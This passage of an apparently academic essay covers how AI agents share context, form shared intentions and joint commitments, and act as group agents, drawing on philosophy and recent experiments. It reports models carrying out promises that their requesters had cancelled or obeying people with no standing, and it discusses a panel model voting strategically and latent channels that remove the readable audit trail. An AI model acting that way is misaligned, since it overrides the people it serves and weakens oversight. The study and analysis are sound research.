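When models have different weights, one model's internal states must be translated before another can use them. Fu and colleagues train a network that converts one model's cache and adds the result to the other's, without changing either model. This raised accuracy by about 3% to 5% over exchanging text. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a trained adapter helps the receiver interpret the sender's last-layer states. *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (2025) presents a method that infers which internal "thoughts" agents share and which are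 private, then passes them on accordingly.

A high-capacity channel may still carry little that the receiver uses. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by swapping the sender's cache for others. In one test, the sender read four made-up facts, each linking a name to a code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, an 8-billion-weight model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that contained no relevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about what guessing among four names would give. With a cache from another puzzle, about 64% of its answers matched that puzzle's solution, so the receiver was clearly reading the cache.

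On standard benchmarks, by contrast, the receiver could work out the answer alone, and a cache from the wrong question scored within 2.8 percentage points of the right one for the main family of models. On a set of medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, but swapping in another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the benefit apparently came from having some well-formed cache, whatever it was about.

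Cheng and colleagues also detected no transfer of private facts in the released version of Fu and colleagues' translator. This may be because both models received the same question during training, so the translator never had to pass on information that only one of them had.

Passing a cache fits the overlap reading much better than the we-mode. B gets a copy of A's state, while A receives nothing and may have no record of the transfer. B also processes the copy as if it were its own earlier context. If A sends a text message saying that the format is final, B can attribute the claim to A, but a cache may leave B in the same state as if it had read the claim itself. The cache does include A's instructions, which may reveal where it came from. Losing track of the source is a drawback for mutual modelling, which depends on tracking who believes what. People also lose the readable trace that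 text messages leave, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) points out doubles as an audit log.

### Two agents that have read the same file

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have both read a file that specifies year-month-day order for dates, but neither knows that the other has read it. They have the same data but no common ground about it, so A's own reading of the file does little to help it predict how B will write dates.

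The operator could privately tell each agent that the other has read the file, but this would add only one level of knowledge, as each delivered message does in the two generals problem. An access log is similarly limited. When B opens the file, it can see that A opened it earlier, but A has to check the log again to learn that B has opened it too.

A better solution is to add a line to both contexts that refers to itself: "Both agents on this task have received this file and this line." If A and B trust the line and each believes the other trusts it, it works like a public event.

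Each agent also has to accept the file and believe that the other accepts it. A might think the date rule is outdated, and B might suspect this. To resolve this, the operator could add an instruction to follow the file, or one agent could propose following it and the other could agree.

### A test with shared stories

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) came close to testing this difference by having language models play a game based on the board game *Dixit*. The storyteller secretly chooses a picture card and gives a clue. The other players add cards of their own that might fit the clue, then vote on which card was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of them guess correctly, so the ideal clue makes sense to one partner and nobody else.

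Without any shared background, the models' clues were often too obvious. All the other players understood the clue in 59% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 75% for GPT-5. Ahuja and colleagues then gave two copies of a model the same ten stories and told each copy which other player had them. The copies played against two agents that didn't have the stories. For the three strongest models, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a card with a turkey on it and alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. Even so, scores for giving clues were only about half the maximum, often because a clue that used a story gave the card away to everyone.

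A further test paired two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Both always had the stories and could remember the last three rounds. Ahuja and colleagues varied only whether they told the models that both had the stories.

| | Told that they share the stories | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: clues that used a story | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: awareness of sharing | 96% | 5% |
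| Gemini 2.5 Pro: points for clues | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5: clues that used a story | 93% | 20% |
| GPT-5: awareness of sharing | 91% | 10% |
| GPT-5: points for clues | 4.8 | 1.2 |

When the models weren't told that others had read the same story, they showed little sign of working it out. A partner who gives or understands a clue that alludes to a story provides evidence of having read it, but the models rarely drew that conclusion. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the models had reasons for a shared belief but didn't form one.

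The two models failed in different ways. GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories, which makes sense for a player with no reason to think anyone else knows them. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept using them and scored slightly better than before, apparently because the stories influenced its clues whether or not it thought about its partner. So overlap sometimes helped by accident, even without common ground.

"Awareness" is the least reliable of these measures because it is based on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they choose. For GPT-5, only a summary of that reasoning is available. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing what they share.

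### Whether likeness can replace messages

Copies might seem to need fewer messages than other partners. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes asking what "we" should do as a way out of endless mutual prediction. This works only if everyone reaches the same answer, which copies seem especially likely to do. If A chooses the fast date format after thinking it through, that is some evidence that B has done the same.

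Copies of a model don't always choose alike, because models usually pick each token partly at random. Suppose each copy independently chooses the faster of two formats 90% of the time. They match in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). If they instead have two tasks to divide, and each independently goes for the first task 90% of the time, they divide the work in only 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whereas two agents tossing coins would do so in 50%. Similarity therefore helps partners who should do the same thing but hinders those who should do different things. Labelling one copy "agent 1" would fix this if both followed the rule that agent 1 takes the first task, but the label would be a small piece of common ground supplied by the operator.

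A model can also be poor at predicting how its own copy will interpret a message. In another of Ahuja and colleagues' games, a player gives a clue to a position on a scale, such as "ephemeral" to "permanent", and the teammate tries to guess the position more accurately than the opposing team. Teammates were always the same model with the same stories, but they beat the opponents' guess only about a third of the time. The errors seemed to come mainly from misjudging how the teammate would interpret the clue.

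Above all, being alike doesn't give one copy the information that only another has read. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the content of the message was decisive when the sender had private facts and made almost no difference when the receiver could solve the problem itself. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) suggest a check that is useful for copies, which is to compare the sender's message with one that the receiver generates for itself using the same amount of computation. If the two help equally, the second agent has contributed extra computation at most. They found that a message's content could be useful even when a separate agent added nothing.

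The same similarity makes agreement between systems weaker evidence. Li and colleagues argue that agreement should count only if the evidence behind it is independent. If ten copies endorse a format after reading the same file, they may all be repeating one mistake.

### Two agents or one

Suppose an operator duplicates A in the middle of a task, so that two copies have the same weights and the same context. If the software removes all randomness and both copies receive the same inputs from then on, they will produce the same outputs, and neither can give the other new information. The two copies could be described as one agent that the computer is running twice.

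The case for counting two identical instances as two is that they can diverge. The operator can stop one and leave the other running. If one runs a test that passes and the other runs a test that fails, they will have different beliefs a moment later and may start to undo each other's work. For planning and safety, it seems best to count them as two as soon as they can receive different inputs or take separate actions. Until they diverge, though, mutual modelling between them is trivial, because whatever one correctly believes about itself is also true of the other.

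Conversely, Zou and colleagues' planner and critic might be better described as one agent working through a series of roles than as two agents collaborating. The critic has the planner's weights and continues from the planner's entire cache, so it is in almost the same position as a single agent that finished planning and was then told to criticise its plan. A and B, by contrast, have separate contexts and can act at the same time, so they have things to tell each other and need to coordinate.

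How we count copies also affects who owes what to whom. Suppose A has told B that it will keep to the agreed format, and the operator then duplicates A. Both copies have the promise in their contexts, although B dealt with only one agent. If the copies count as one agent, either of them breaks the promise by changing the format. If they count as two, it isn't clear whether the promise binds both, or whether one may change the format as long as the other keeps to it.

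## Shared intentions and joint commitments

Rival coding agents, like chess players, can have plenty of common ground. If A and B worked for competing teams, both might accept that only one team's data format can win. But they would not be working together toward a single outcome.

Ordinary traffic lacks this too. Cohen and Levesque (1991) point out in *Teamwork* that drivers act at the same time and coordinate through signs and the rules of the road, but this would not usually be called teamwork unless the drivers had decided to travel together, as in a convoy.

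Philosophers use the term "shared intention" for whatever distinguishes acting together from merely acting in parallel. *Three strategies for shared intention* (Butterfill, 2025) sorts theories of shared intention by who they say has the intention. On the reductive strategy, a shared intention is a pattern of ordinary intentions and beliefs, each belonging to one individual. On the plural subject strategy, one intention belongs to several people at once, in the way that siblings share a parent. On the aggregate strategy, the intention belongs to a group that is distinct from its members, much as a barrier of protesters stays the same barrier when one protester replaces another.

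### Bratman's interlocking plans

Michael Bratman's theory is the best-known reductive one. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, starts from how individuals plan. Someone who intends to visit her sister in Boston next month has to work out how to get there, can't also book a trip to Paris for the same days, and shouldn't keep reopening the question without new information. These are demands of means-end coherence, consistency and stability. Bratman argues that the same demands lead to joint action when people's intentions are about what they do together. If A and B are moving a program to a new data format, his conditions are:

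1. Each intends that the two of them move the program to the new format. ("The two of them" is neutral here and would cover agents working separately, since the definition would otherwise be circular.)
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. A can't plan to lock B out and rewrite B's code itself.
3. Each intends that their plans mesh and that they adjust to each other along the way. Plans mesh if both can succeed, even if they differ.
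4. Other things being equal, each will keep its intention if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open, so each has evidence of what the other intends.

The intentions must then produce the result through that mutual adjustment.

Suppose A's conversion script needs a sample of old data that only B has. B intends that the two of them complete the move, and A's part is a means to that, so means-end coherence gives B a reason to send the sample. B would not have this reason if it intended only to update its own code. Consistency also gives B a reason to avoid edits that would break A's script. Given B's intention, ordinary planning is enough to make it cooperate.

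Bratman argues that A can intend what the pair will do, even though that is partly up to B, if A can predict that B will keep its intention as long as A does. A might be able to predict this because neither can succeed alone, because neither sees any point in trying alone, or because they have exchanged promises. But this interdependence also makes the pair fragile, because if A wrongly concludes that B has given up, A has a reason to give up as well.

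In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig tests Bratman's conditions on some awkward cases. In one, four people live around a courtyard, and each knows that the other three practise the national anthem at six with their windows open. Each decides to join in so that all four will sing it together, but thinks the others don't know about this. They sing together, but not as a joint action, because none expects the others to intend to sing together.

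It is harder to say how well plans must mesh. Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, but Jake misunderstands where to start. They still cover the whole house between them, and they seem to have painted it together although their plans didn't quite fit. By contrast, two mafiosi from rival families each plan to lure the other to the same deserted lot in Miami, force him into the boot of a car and take him to New York. Their plans mesh until they reach the lot, but they don't share an intention to travel together. Ludwig thinks partners need roughly the same understanding of their roles when they act, but he leaves open how closely their understandings must match.

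Ludwig also doubts that interdependence and common knowledge belong in the account. People may have little confidence in each other and go ahead anyway because the stakes are high. If their interlocking intentions succeed, they have surely acted together. Bratman can reply to this, and to Blomberg's similar objection, that he claims only to give sufficient conditions for joint action. The reply works, but it means that two agents who fail one of his conditions may still be acting jointly.

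Partners can share an intention for different reasons, which becomes a problem when they have to make a decision together. A might prefer a fast format because its tests keep timing out, while B prefers a readable one because people review its code. They could agree on every fact about the formats and still disagree about which to use. In *Shared Agency* (2014), Bratman describes a kind of common ground that helps with this: shared policies about what counts as a reason and how much weight it gets. A and B might adopt the policy that compatibility with old data matters more than speed when they choose formats. Neither would have to change its own preferences. Such a policy is itself a general shared intention about how to deliberate.

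### Gilbert's joint commitments

Marta and José are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta can demand that he keep walking and rebuke him for stopping. A bystander can't, at least not in the same way. If José announces that he is going home, Marta may feel that he should have asked for her agreement first. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) takes these reactions to show that people who act together owe it to each other to do their parts, and that nobody can drop out without fault unless the others agree.

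She explains this through joint commitment. In the basic case, people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others and this is common knowledge between them. A and B have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse the goal "as a body", meaning that their combined actions should resemble those of a single agent with that goal. They act together when each acts in light of this commitment to fulfil it.

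Because A and B impose the commitment together, each has the authority to demand that the other conform, and neither can cancel it alone. Gilbert allows the parties to build in exceptions. For example, when Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks with him for as long as it suits them both, she can stop whenever she likes.

People often form joint commitments by agreement, but they don't have to. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) gives an example in which Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and the two exchange pleased looks and start working out the details.

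Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment a "plural subject", so her theory seems closest to Butterfill's plural subject strategy. In *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, Smith (2015) takes the term to refer only to the committed people, not to an additional mind. He says the main practical difference from Bratman's theory is how a shared intention ends. Any party can end a Bratmanian shared intention by dropping its own intention, whereas a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to cancel it.

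So if A privately abandons the agreed format, B can still hold A to it on Gilbert's view. On Bratman's view, the shared intention has ended, and B's complaint needs another basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman appeals to a moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have intentionally created in others.

Gilbert has two main arguments against explaining joint action in terms of personal intentions. One is that a group can have a goal that none of its members has. Suppose Marta and José agree to walk to the bank, but Marta plans to start a quarrel halfway so that they give up the walk, and José plans to complain about his knee for the same reason. Gilbert thinks getting to the bank is still their collective goal because they agreed on it.

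The other argument concerns stability. Gilbert's *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency* (2022) describes a buyer called Dee who wants artificial creatures that can carry a table up her steps and play string quartets. One firm offers creatures built to Bratman's design, but Dee worries that any of them could change its mind and walk off, and the firm can't guarantee that adding a moral sense would prevent this. She buys from Gilbert's firm, whose creatures can make joint commitments and understand that they can't cancel them alone.

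Dee's choice shows that joint commitment would be useful, but not that joint action consists of it. It also isn't clear that her choice makes the creatures more reliable. A creature can understand that it has no right to leave and leave anyway, and a designer could make Bratman's creatures less willing to abandon their intentions.

In reply to Gilbert, Bratman doubts that people owe each other anything if they walk together for only a moment, if they are torturing someone together, or if one has coerced or deceived the other into taking part. He adds that two devotees of Ayn Rand could play in a quartet after each announcing that they have no obligations. Gilbert answers the immoral cases by saying that joint commitment creates a special, non-moral kind of obligation, so two torturers are in a position to rebuke each other for slacking even though they shouldn't be torturing anyone.

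Bratman's *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022) distinguishes two parts of our ordinary idea of acting together, a rough understanding of what the activity is and a rough understanding of what participants normally owe each other. In his view, Gilbert builds the second into the first. If Marta and José both intend to stop, their intentions explain why the walk will break down, so whatever they agreed isn't functioning as an intention. Gilbert would say that a collective goal can motivate people by itself, just as "we are storming the Bastille" explains why someone is rushing forward. Bratman allows that recognising an obligation might lead Marta to form the intention to walk after all. He and Gilbert would then nearly agree on what makes her walk, but they would still disagree about whether there was a shared goal before she formed the intention.

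Bratman better explains how A and B coordinate, because only their intentions can guide their edits, while Gilbert better explains what changes when B says "agreed". But critics say Gilbert's theory is circular, because openly expressing readiness to each other already looks like something people do together. Her theory also requires common knowledge, and Halpern and Moses proved that messages can't create common knowledge if any of them might get lost.

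### We-intentions and Tomasello's joint agency

John Searle thinks the "we-intentions" of the dancers in his park example can't be built from ordinary intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of business school graduates who believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each intends to pursue his own interests and thereby do his part in helping humanity, and each may believe the others intend the same, but they don't act together.

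The example counts against simpler reductive theories, which require only that each person intend to do his part and have certain beliefs about the others. It is less of a problem for Bratman, because the graduates don't intend to help humanity through each other's intentions and meshing plans.

Someone can also have a we-intention without a partner. A person pushing a stalled car could have one even if the man beside him is only stretching his calves, or if nobody else is there. Likewise, an agent could have a we-intention about a teammate that its operator never started. Bratman and Gilbert both object that Searle leaves out the practical relations between participants. Searle's theory also doesn't fit neatly into any of Butterfill's strategies, because the intention belongs to one individual but isn't an ordinary one.

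Michael Tomasello requires partners to know together, in common ground, that they share a goal. The courtyard singers don't meet this requirement, because each has the goal but thinks the others don't know about it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, his account also has partners attend jointly to whatever matters for the goal, each from their own perspective, and tell each other things that will help with the other's role. Commitment deals with the risk that someone will be tempted to opt out. Gilbert's demands and rebukes therefore have a practical purpose, but not every joint action depends on them.

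Butterfill suggests that these theories may not all be rivals. Two people facing a pile of dirty dishes could read Bratman, write down the intentions he lists and act on them. Another pair could think of themselves as the plural subject of one intention, and a third could ask what an aggregate agent with certain preferences would do. With practice, each pair would act this way without thinking about it, and a different theory would be true of each. Butterfill acknowledges that following a theory's instructions together may already require a shared intention, which limits the argument. Still, the argument applies unusually well to AI agents, because an operator can write a theory into their instructions. Agents given Gilbert's theory would ask to be released before abandoning a task, whereas agents given Bratman's might not.

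### Why partners must report success and failure

Computer scientists began to specify such agents around 1990. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines joint commitment in terms of individuals' goals and beliefs, so its theory is reductive. The paper derives from this definition a duty to tell partners when a goal is achieved or hopeless.

They start with one agent. A has p as a persistent goal if A believes p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until A believes that p is true or that it never will be. (A may also drop the goal if its reason for having it goes away.)

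This definition can't be extended to a pair just by replacing belief with common belief. Under that version, A and B would both want p until it was common belief that p was true or impossible. Suppose A alone discovers that p is impossible. A rational agent can't keep pursuing what it believes to be impossible, so A drops the goal. But the definition requires A to keep it, because there is no common belief yet that p is impossible. So if either agent might make such a discovery, the two never had a joint goal of this kind.

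Levesque and colleagues solve this with a weak goal. A has p as a weak goal if one of these is true:

- A doesn't believe p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
- A believes p is true, and wants this to become common belief.
- A believes p can never be true, and wants this to become common belief.

A and B are jointly committed to p if it is common belief that p is currently false and that both want p to be true. It must also remain common belief that each has p as a weak goal, until it is common belief that p is true, that p is impossible, or that the reason for pursuing p no longer holds.

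Suppose p is "the program uses the new format", and A discovers that the format can't store dates before 1970, which the program needs. The duty to tell B follows in four steps:

1. A now believes p is impossible, so A no longer wants p.
2. It isn't yet common belief that p is impossible. By the definition, it is therefore still common belief that A has p as a weak goal.
3. The theory assumes that agents are right about their own goals, so A does have p as a weak goal.
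4. A doesn't want p and doesn't believe it is true, which leaves only the last of the three options. A wants it to become common belief that p is impossible.

Unless A changes its mind about the format, it keeps this goal until the discovery is common belief between A and B. If A had found that p was already true, it would, by the same argument, have the goal of making that common belief. Levesque and colleagues note that this explains why contracts usually specify something to deliver, since doing the work isn't enough if the other party can't tell that it's done.

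Without this duty, B could be left writing code for a format that A has abandoned. The pair can also stop cooperating even if neither discovers anything. When one driver is leading another home, the follower may pull over because of car trouble, and the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on. The follower may foresee this and be afraid to pull over. If A goes quiet during a long test, B might assume that A has given up and undo its own half of the change. With the duty in place, B can take silence to mean that A is still working. B also can't drop the goal merely because it suspects that A has.

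The theory assumes that the agents can always reach common belief eventually. This assumption fails if A crashes before sending its message, or if no number of acknowledgements would be enough. For such cases, Levesque and colleagues suggest including an expiry date in the reason for the goal. A and B might agree to work on the new format only until Friday, so that B isn't committed forever if A disappears.

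Their agents can't leave just because something better comes up, which would please Gilbert. But once A believes the goal is impossible, it only has to inform B, whereas Gilbert would normally have it ask for B's concurrence. (She treats incapacity as a special case, in which people usually just say that they have to stop.)

### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal determines when partners may stop, but not how they divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996) address this in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* with a theory called SharedPlans. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetiser, Dan makes lasagne, and they make the dessert together. They must both know how they will make the dessert. Neither needs the full recipe for the dish the other is making alone, but they do need to notice if both will want the same pan at the same time.

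A group has a collaborative plan for an action when its members have:

- common belief about a recipe for the action, which may be incomplete;
- individual intentions that the group do the action, and that their partners succeed in their parts;
- individual or collaborative plans for each part.

Intending that a partner succeed differs from intending to do something oneself. If Dan is making lasagne and Kate is making an appetiser, Dan doesn't intend to make the appetiser, but his intention that Kate succeed gives him a reason to leave her the pan. An earlier version of SharedPlans lacked a proper account of this commitment to a partner's success, so it couldn't explain why Kate would help if Dan's lasagne went wrong.

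The plan can be partial. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, or the two may not have settled who does what. They fill the gaps through further planning, often after the work has started. This suits coding agents, which can rarely foresee every change. A and B would need a common understanding of the interface between their parts, though neither would need to share the details of its own code. But the theory helps them little if they disagree about what the interface includes, as when A treats the order of the fields as a private detail and B's code depends on it.

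Both theories describe what a well-designed agent should do. Grosz and Kraus intended theirs as a specification for designers, not as a program to run directly. Nobody designs a language model's commitments in this way, so researchers need experiments to find out whether the model keeps track of them.

### Who may release an agent from a promise

If an assistant promises Alice that it will book a room, Alice can release it from the promise, but a colleague can't unless Alice or the assistant's operator has authorised them to. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) call the right to release an agent from a promise "standing" and test whether language models respect it.

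Each test took place in a scripted workplace chat. A team member asked the assistant to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise into the chat, using the same wording in every situation. In most tests, someone later tried to cancel the request: the requester, a colleague the requester had named to decide, another colleague, the requester's manager or a bot. They might cancel outright, hint at cancelling, report that the requester had cancelled, or claim that the task was impossible. In one situation, the requester cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. After a short or long stretch of unrelated messages, an automated notice appeared in the chat, showing that the condition was met.

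Wei and colleagues combined 15 such situations with two lengths of delay, eight kinds of promise, three wordings, and the presence or absence of a policy saying who could cancel. This made 1,440 episodes, and they report results on the 1,080 they hadn't used for tuning. They counted both promises wrongly dropped and promises wrongly kept, because an assistant could avoid either error alone by always keeping or always dropping its promises.

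| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after the requester cancelled outright | Dropped it on the word of someone without standing | The same, with the policy | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead after all" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% | 13% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% | 56% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% | 21% | 72% |
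| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% | 24% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Only the marked column shows tests with the policy. The standing columns cover outright cancellations and hints, and count only cases where the assistant didn't check with the requester. The marked column also includes managers, whose status was unclear without the policy.

Small models often carried out promises that the requester had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge the cancellation and then book the room anyway a few turns later. Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol hardly ever did this, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs, respectively, when a colleague cancelled it outright. The overall figure for gpt-6.1-sol is much lower because it usually checked with the requester after a colleague's hint or a bot's notice. Llama's results are hard to interpret because it dropped promises about as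 often when nobody had cancelled them.

Wei and colleagues then tested which information would help the models. Reminding them whom they owed the promise to made most models less likely to drop it when the wrong person told them to. But the reminder made Gemma more likely to carry out a promise that the requester, or the person they had named, had cancelled. The rate rose from 53% to 74%. The reminder still listed the promise as open after the requester had cancelled it. Adding a note that the promise had been cancelled lowered the rate to 32%.

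The models could also keep such a record themselves. When Qwen3.5-9B kept a ledger of its promises, it carried out 6% of the cancelled ones, compared with 67% without the ledger. But when the models had the ledger and no policy, they recorded cancellations by people with no standing to cancel as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. Adding the ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's accuracy on the whole test from 49% to 83%.

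Whether a language model tracks to whom it owes a commitment depends on the model and its instructions. With the policy, gpt-6.1-sol almost never let the wrong person cancel, although it was given no list of its promises, so it must have been able to work out from the chat who was owed each promise. Without the policy, it had the same chat but still let colleagues cancel outright, apparently because it didn't treat that information as decisive. Qwen3.5-9B's main problem was that it lost track of whether the promise still stood, and the policy didn't fix this.

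In these models, the ability to follow a plan did not reliably come with respect for other people's claims on it, which is roughly what one would expect from Bratman's separation of the two. The result doesn't refute Gilbert, whose theory concerns what people mean by acting together. The experiment is also limited because the models hadn't made the promises themselves, the other participants followed a script, and most runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off. When Wei and colleagues switched it on for the smaller models, those models carried out fewer cancelled promises but gave way to the wrong people more often.

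The promises also bound only the assistant, so the requester could cancel them without the assistant's agreement. If A promises B to keep to a format and the operator then duplicates A, B can release both copies from the promise. A joint commitment between A and B would be harder to cancel because both parties would have to agree, and B would have to know whether one copy of A can agree on behalf of the other.

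## When the group is itself an agent

When a manager signs a contract for a company, the company is bound by it, even if most of the staff don't know about the contract. This works because people treat the company as an agent in its own right. If the copies of A formed an agent of this kind, one copy might be able to agree on behalf of them all.

A group can act jointly without being an agent itself. Striking workers act jointly, but according to List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the only agents involved are the individual workers, even if they share an intention. People can also belong to a group agent without acting jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student whose rocket research the United States funds in order to win the space race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it. But people taking part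 in a joint action are supposed to be committed to its aim, and the student cares about a career and a mortgage, not the space race.

Building on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, List says that an agent must meet at least three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, as beliefs do.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, as desires and goals do.
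- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

A person meets all three conditions if they believe there is tea in the kitchen, want some and go to get it. A firm might also meet them if it has a sales forecast, a profit target and staff who carry out its decisions. The conditions don't depend on what an agent is made of, and List suggests thinking of a group agent as an AI system that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

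List also argues that calling a group an agent is more than a metaphor. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents. If nobody can explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. For List, though, this explanatory success is only evidence of agency, and something is an agent because it meets the conditions.

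Whether a group is itself an agent can affect who is responsible for harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility. A large group of AI agents could leave a similar gap.

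### Three models and a vote

A group might seem able to form its beliefs just by taking a majority vote on each question. Suppose three models review the code A and B wrote. Let p be "the code is fast enough" and q be "the code reads old data correctly". The operator wants to release the code only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
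| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If each model were equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on p and q, independently of the others, the dilemma would arise in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9% of the time.

Such a result is acceptable in an opinion poll, but it causes trouble for a group that acts on its views. The panel might tell A that the code is fast enough and tell B that it reads old data correctly, then refuse to release the code because it judged that the two weren't both true. A and B would not know what to fix.

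The three majority verdicts can't all be true, so any consistent set of answers must overrule at least one majority. In a premise-based procedure, the models vote only on p and q, and the panel draws the conclusion. It accepts "p and q", overruling Models 2 and 3. In a conclusion-based procedure, the models vote only on "p and q", and the panel rejects it. The panel must then also reject p or q, though a majority supports each, and the vote doesn't determine which. The panel could instead require a majority of more than two-thirds on every proposition, which guarantees consistent verdicts on three propositions. With three models, that requires unanimity, and these three aren't unanimous on any of the propositions.

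List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general. Suppose a procedure must handle any combination of consistent views, give every member's views equal weight, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the votes on that proposition. When the propositions are logically connected, such a procedure will sometimes give inconsistent or incomplete answers. As List points out, the group's views can still depend entirely on its members' views, but the dependence has to be holistic, meaning that the group's view on a proposition can't be worked out from the members' views on that proposition alone.

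A group can even reach a decision that every member opposes. In the encyclopedia's example, three colleagues will take the train from the airport in Chicago only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. Each thinks the train fails a different condition, so all three are against taking it. But two of the three think it meets any given condition, so in a premise-based vote, where they vote on each condition separately, the group decides to take the train.

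Pettit concludes that some groups have minds of their own. The group moves rationally from its premises to a conclusion that no member holds. The same votes can lead the panel to release the code or to block it, depending on the procedure, so knowing what every member thinks is not enough to know what the group thinks.

### What a sceptic can reply

A sceptic can say that the three colleagues board the train because each of them wants the group to stick to its own decisions, and that these individual aims explain the outcome without a group mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply makes strong assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality. The reply also doesn't fit the panel of models well, because the operator's script applies the procedure and the models may not know it exists. The sceptic could say that the operator's design explains the panel's consistency,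 but a developer's training explains much of a single model's consistency too, and that isn't usually taken to settle whether the model is an agent.

Another objection is that members can vote strategically. Model 2 thinks the code is fast enough but that it misreads old data, so Model 2 wants to block the release. If it knows that the panel uses the premise-based procedure, it can vote against p as well. The majority then rejects p, and the panel blocks the release, as it would have under the conclusion-based procedure. The members' preferences explain the result, and the procedure that supposedly gave the group its own view has made no difference. This seems a serious problem for committees of people with something at stake. It matters less for members that report each view honestly, or that don't know how the script will combine their votes.

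*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes Velasquez's objection that only individual people have intentions in the full sense, because each has a conscious mind, and that groups have them only in an "as if" sense. This may be a good reason to distinguish a company from its staff, but it is a poor reason to distinguish a group of language models from its members unless the members are conscious. If one model can have beliefs in the thin sense that applies to software, a group of models presumably can too.

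*A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (Troquard, 2025) offers sceptics a way to describe what groups do. It builds on the notion of successful assistance, in which A assists B in achieving an outcome if B tries to achieve it and A ensures that, if B tries, the outcome happens. A group brings something about when a suitable network of such assistance connects its members. For instance, three people lift a piano when each assists the other two. The whole group neither gives nor receives assistance, so the logic requires no agent beyond the members and smaller groups of them. The members don't need to be collectively aware of the goal either. The logic can therefore describe A and B as having migrated the code together when neither did it alone. But it describes one achievement at a time, and the case for group agents rests on groups that keep their views consistent over many decisions.

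### A causal test

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, define collective agency without making any claim about minds. They count a group as a collective agent when we can correctly predict its joint behaviour by treating that behaviour as the rational pursuit of a goal. These predictions must also cover what the group would do if conditions changed.

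The analysis begins with a detailed causal model of the group. Some of its variables describe what happens, such as an action or a reward. Each of these is paired with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that produces it. The mechanism behind a decision is the decision-maker's policy. An observer can then ask how changing one mechanism would affect another.

A decision-maker is an agent with a certain goal if it adopts a policy that is rational for that goal however the other mechanisms are set. A rational policy here is usually a best response, meaning that no other policy would give a higher expected payoff. By this definition, even a rock is an agent, with a goal that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it would behave differently under some change in the other mechanisms.

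The observer then writes a simpler model in which a single variable can stand for the whole group. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, and the other, ω, turns changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

τ(outcomes of the detailed model after y) = outcomes of the simple model after ω(y).

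The observer must get the same result whether they change the real group and then simplify, or simplify first and then make the corresponding change. A group is a collective agent if a simple model passes this test and the variable representing the group in that model is an agent.

The main example is a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward for each action accurately. The actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest, so neither part is trying to get the reward.

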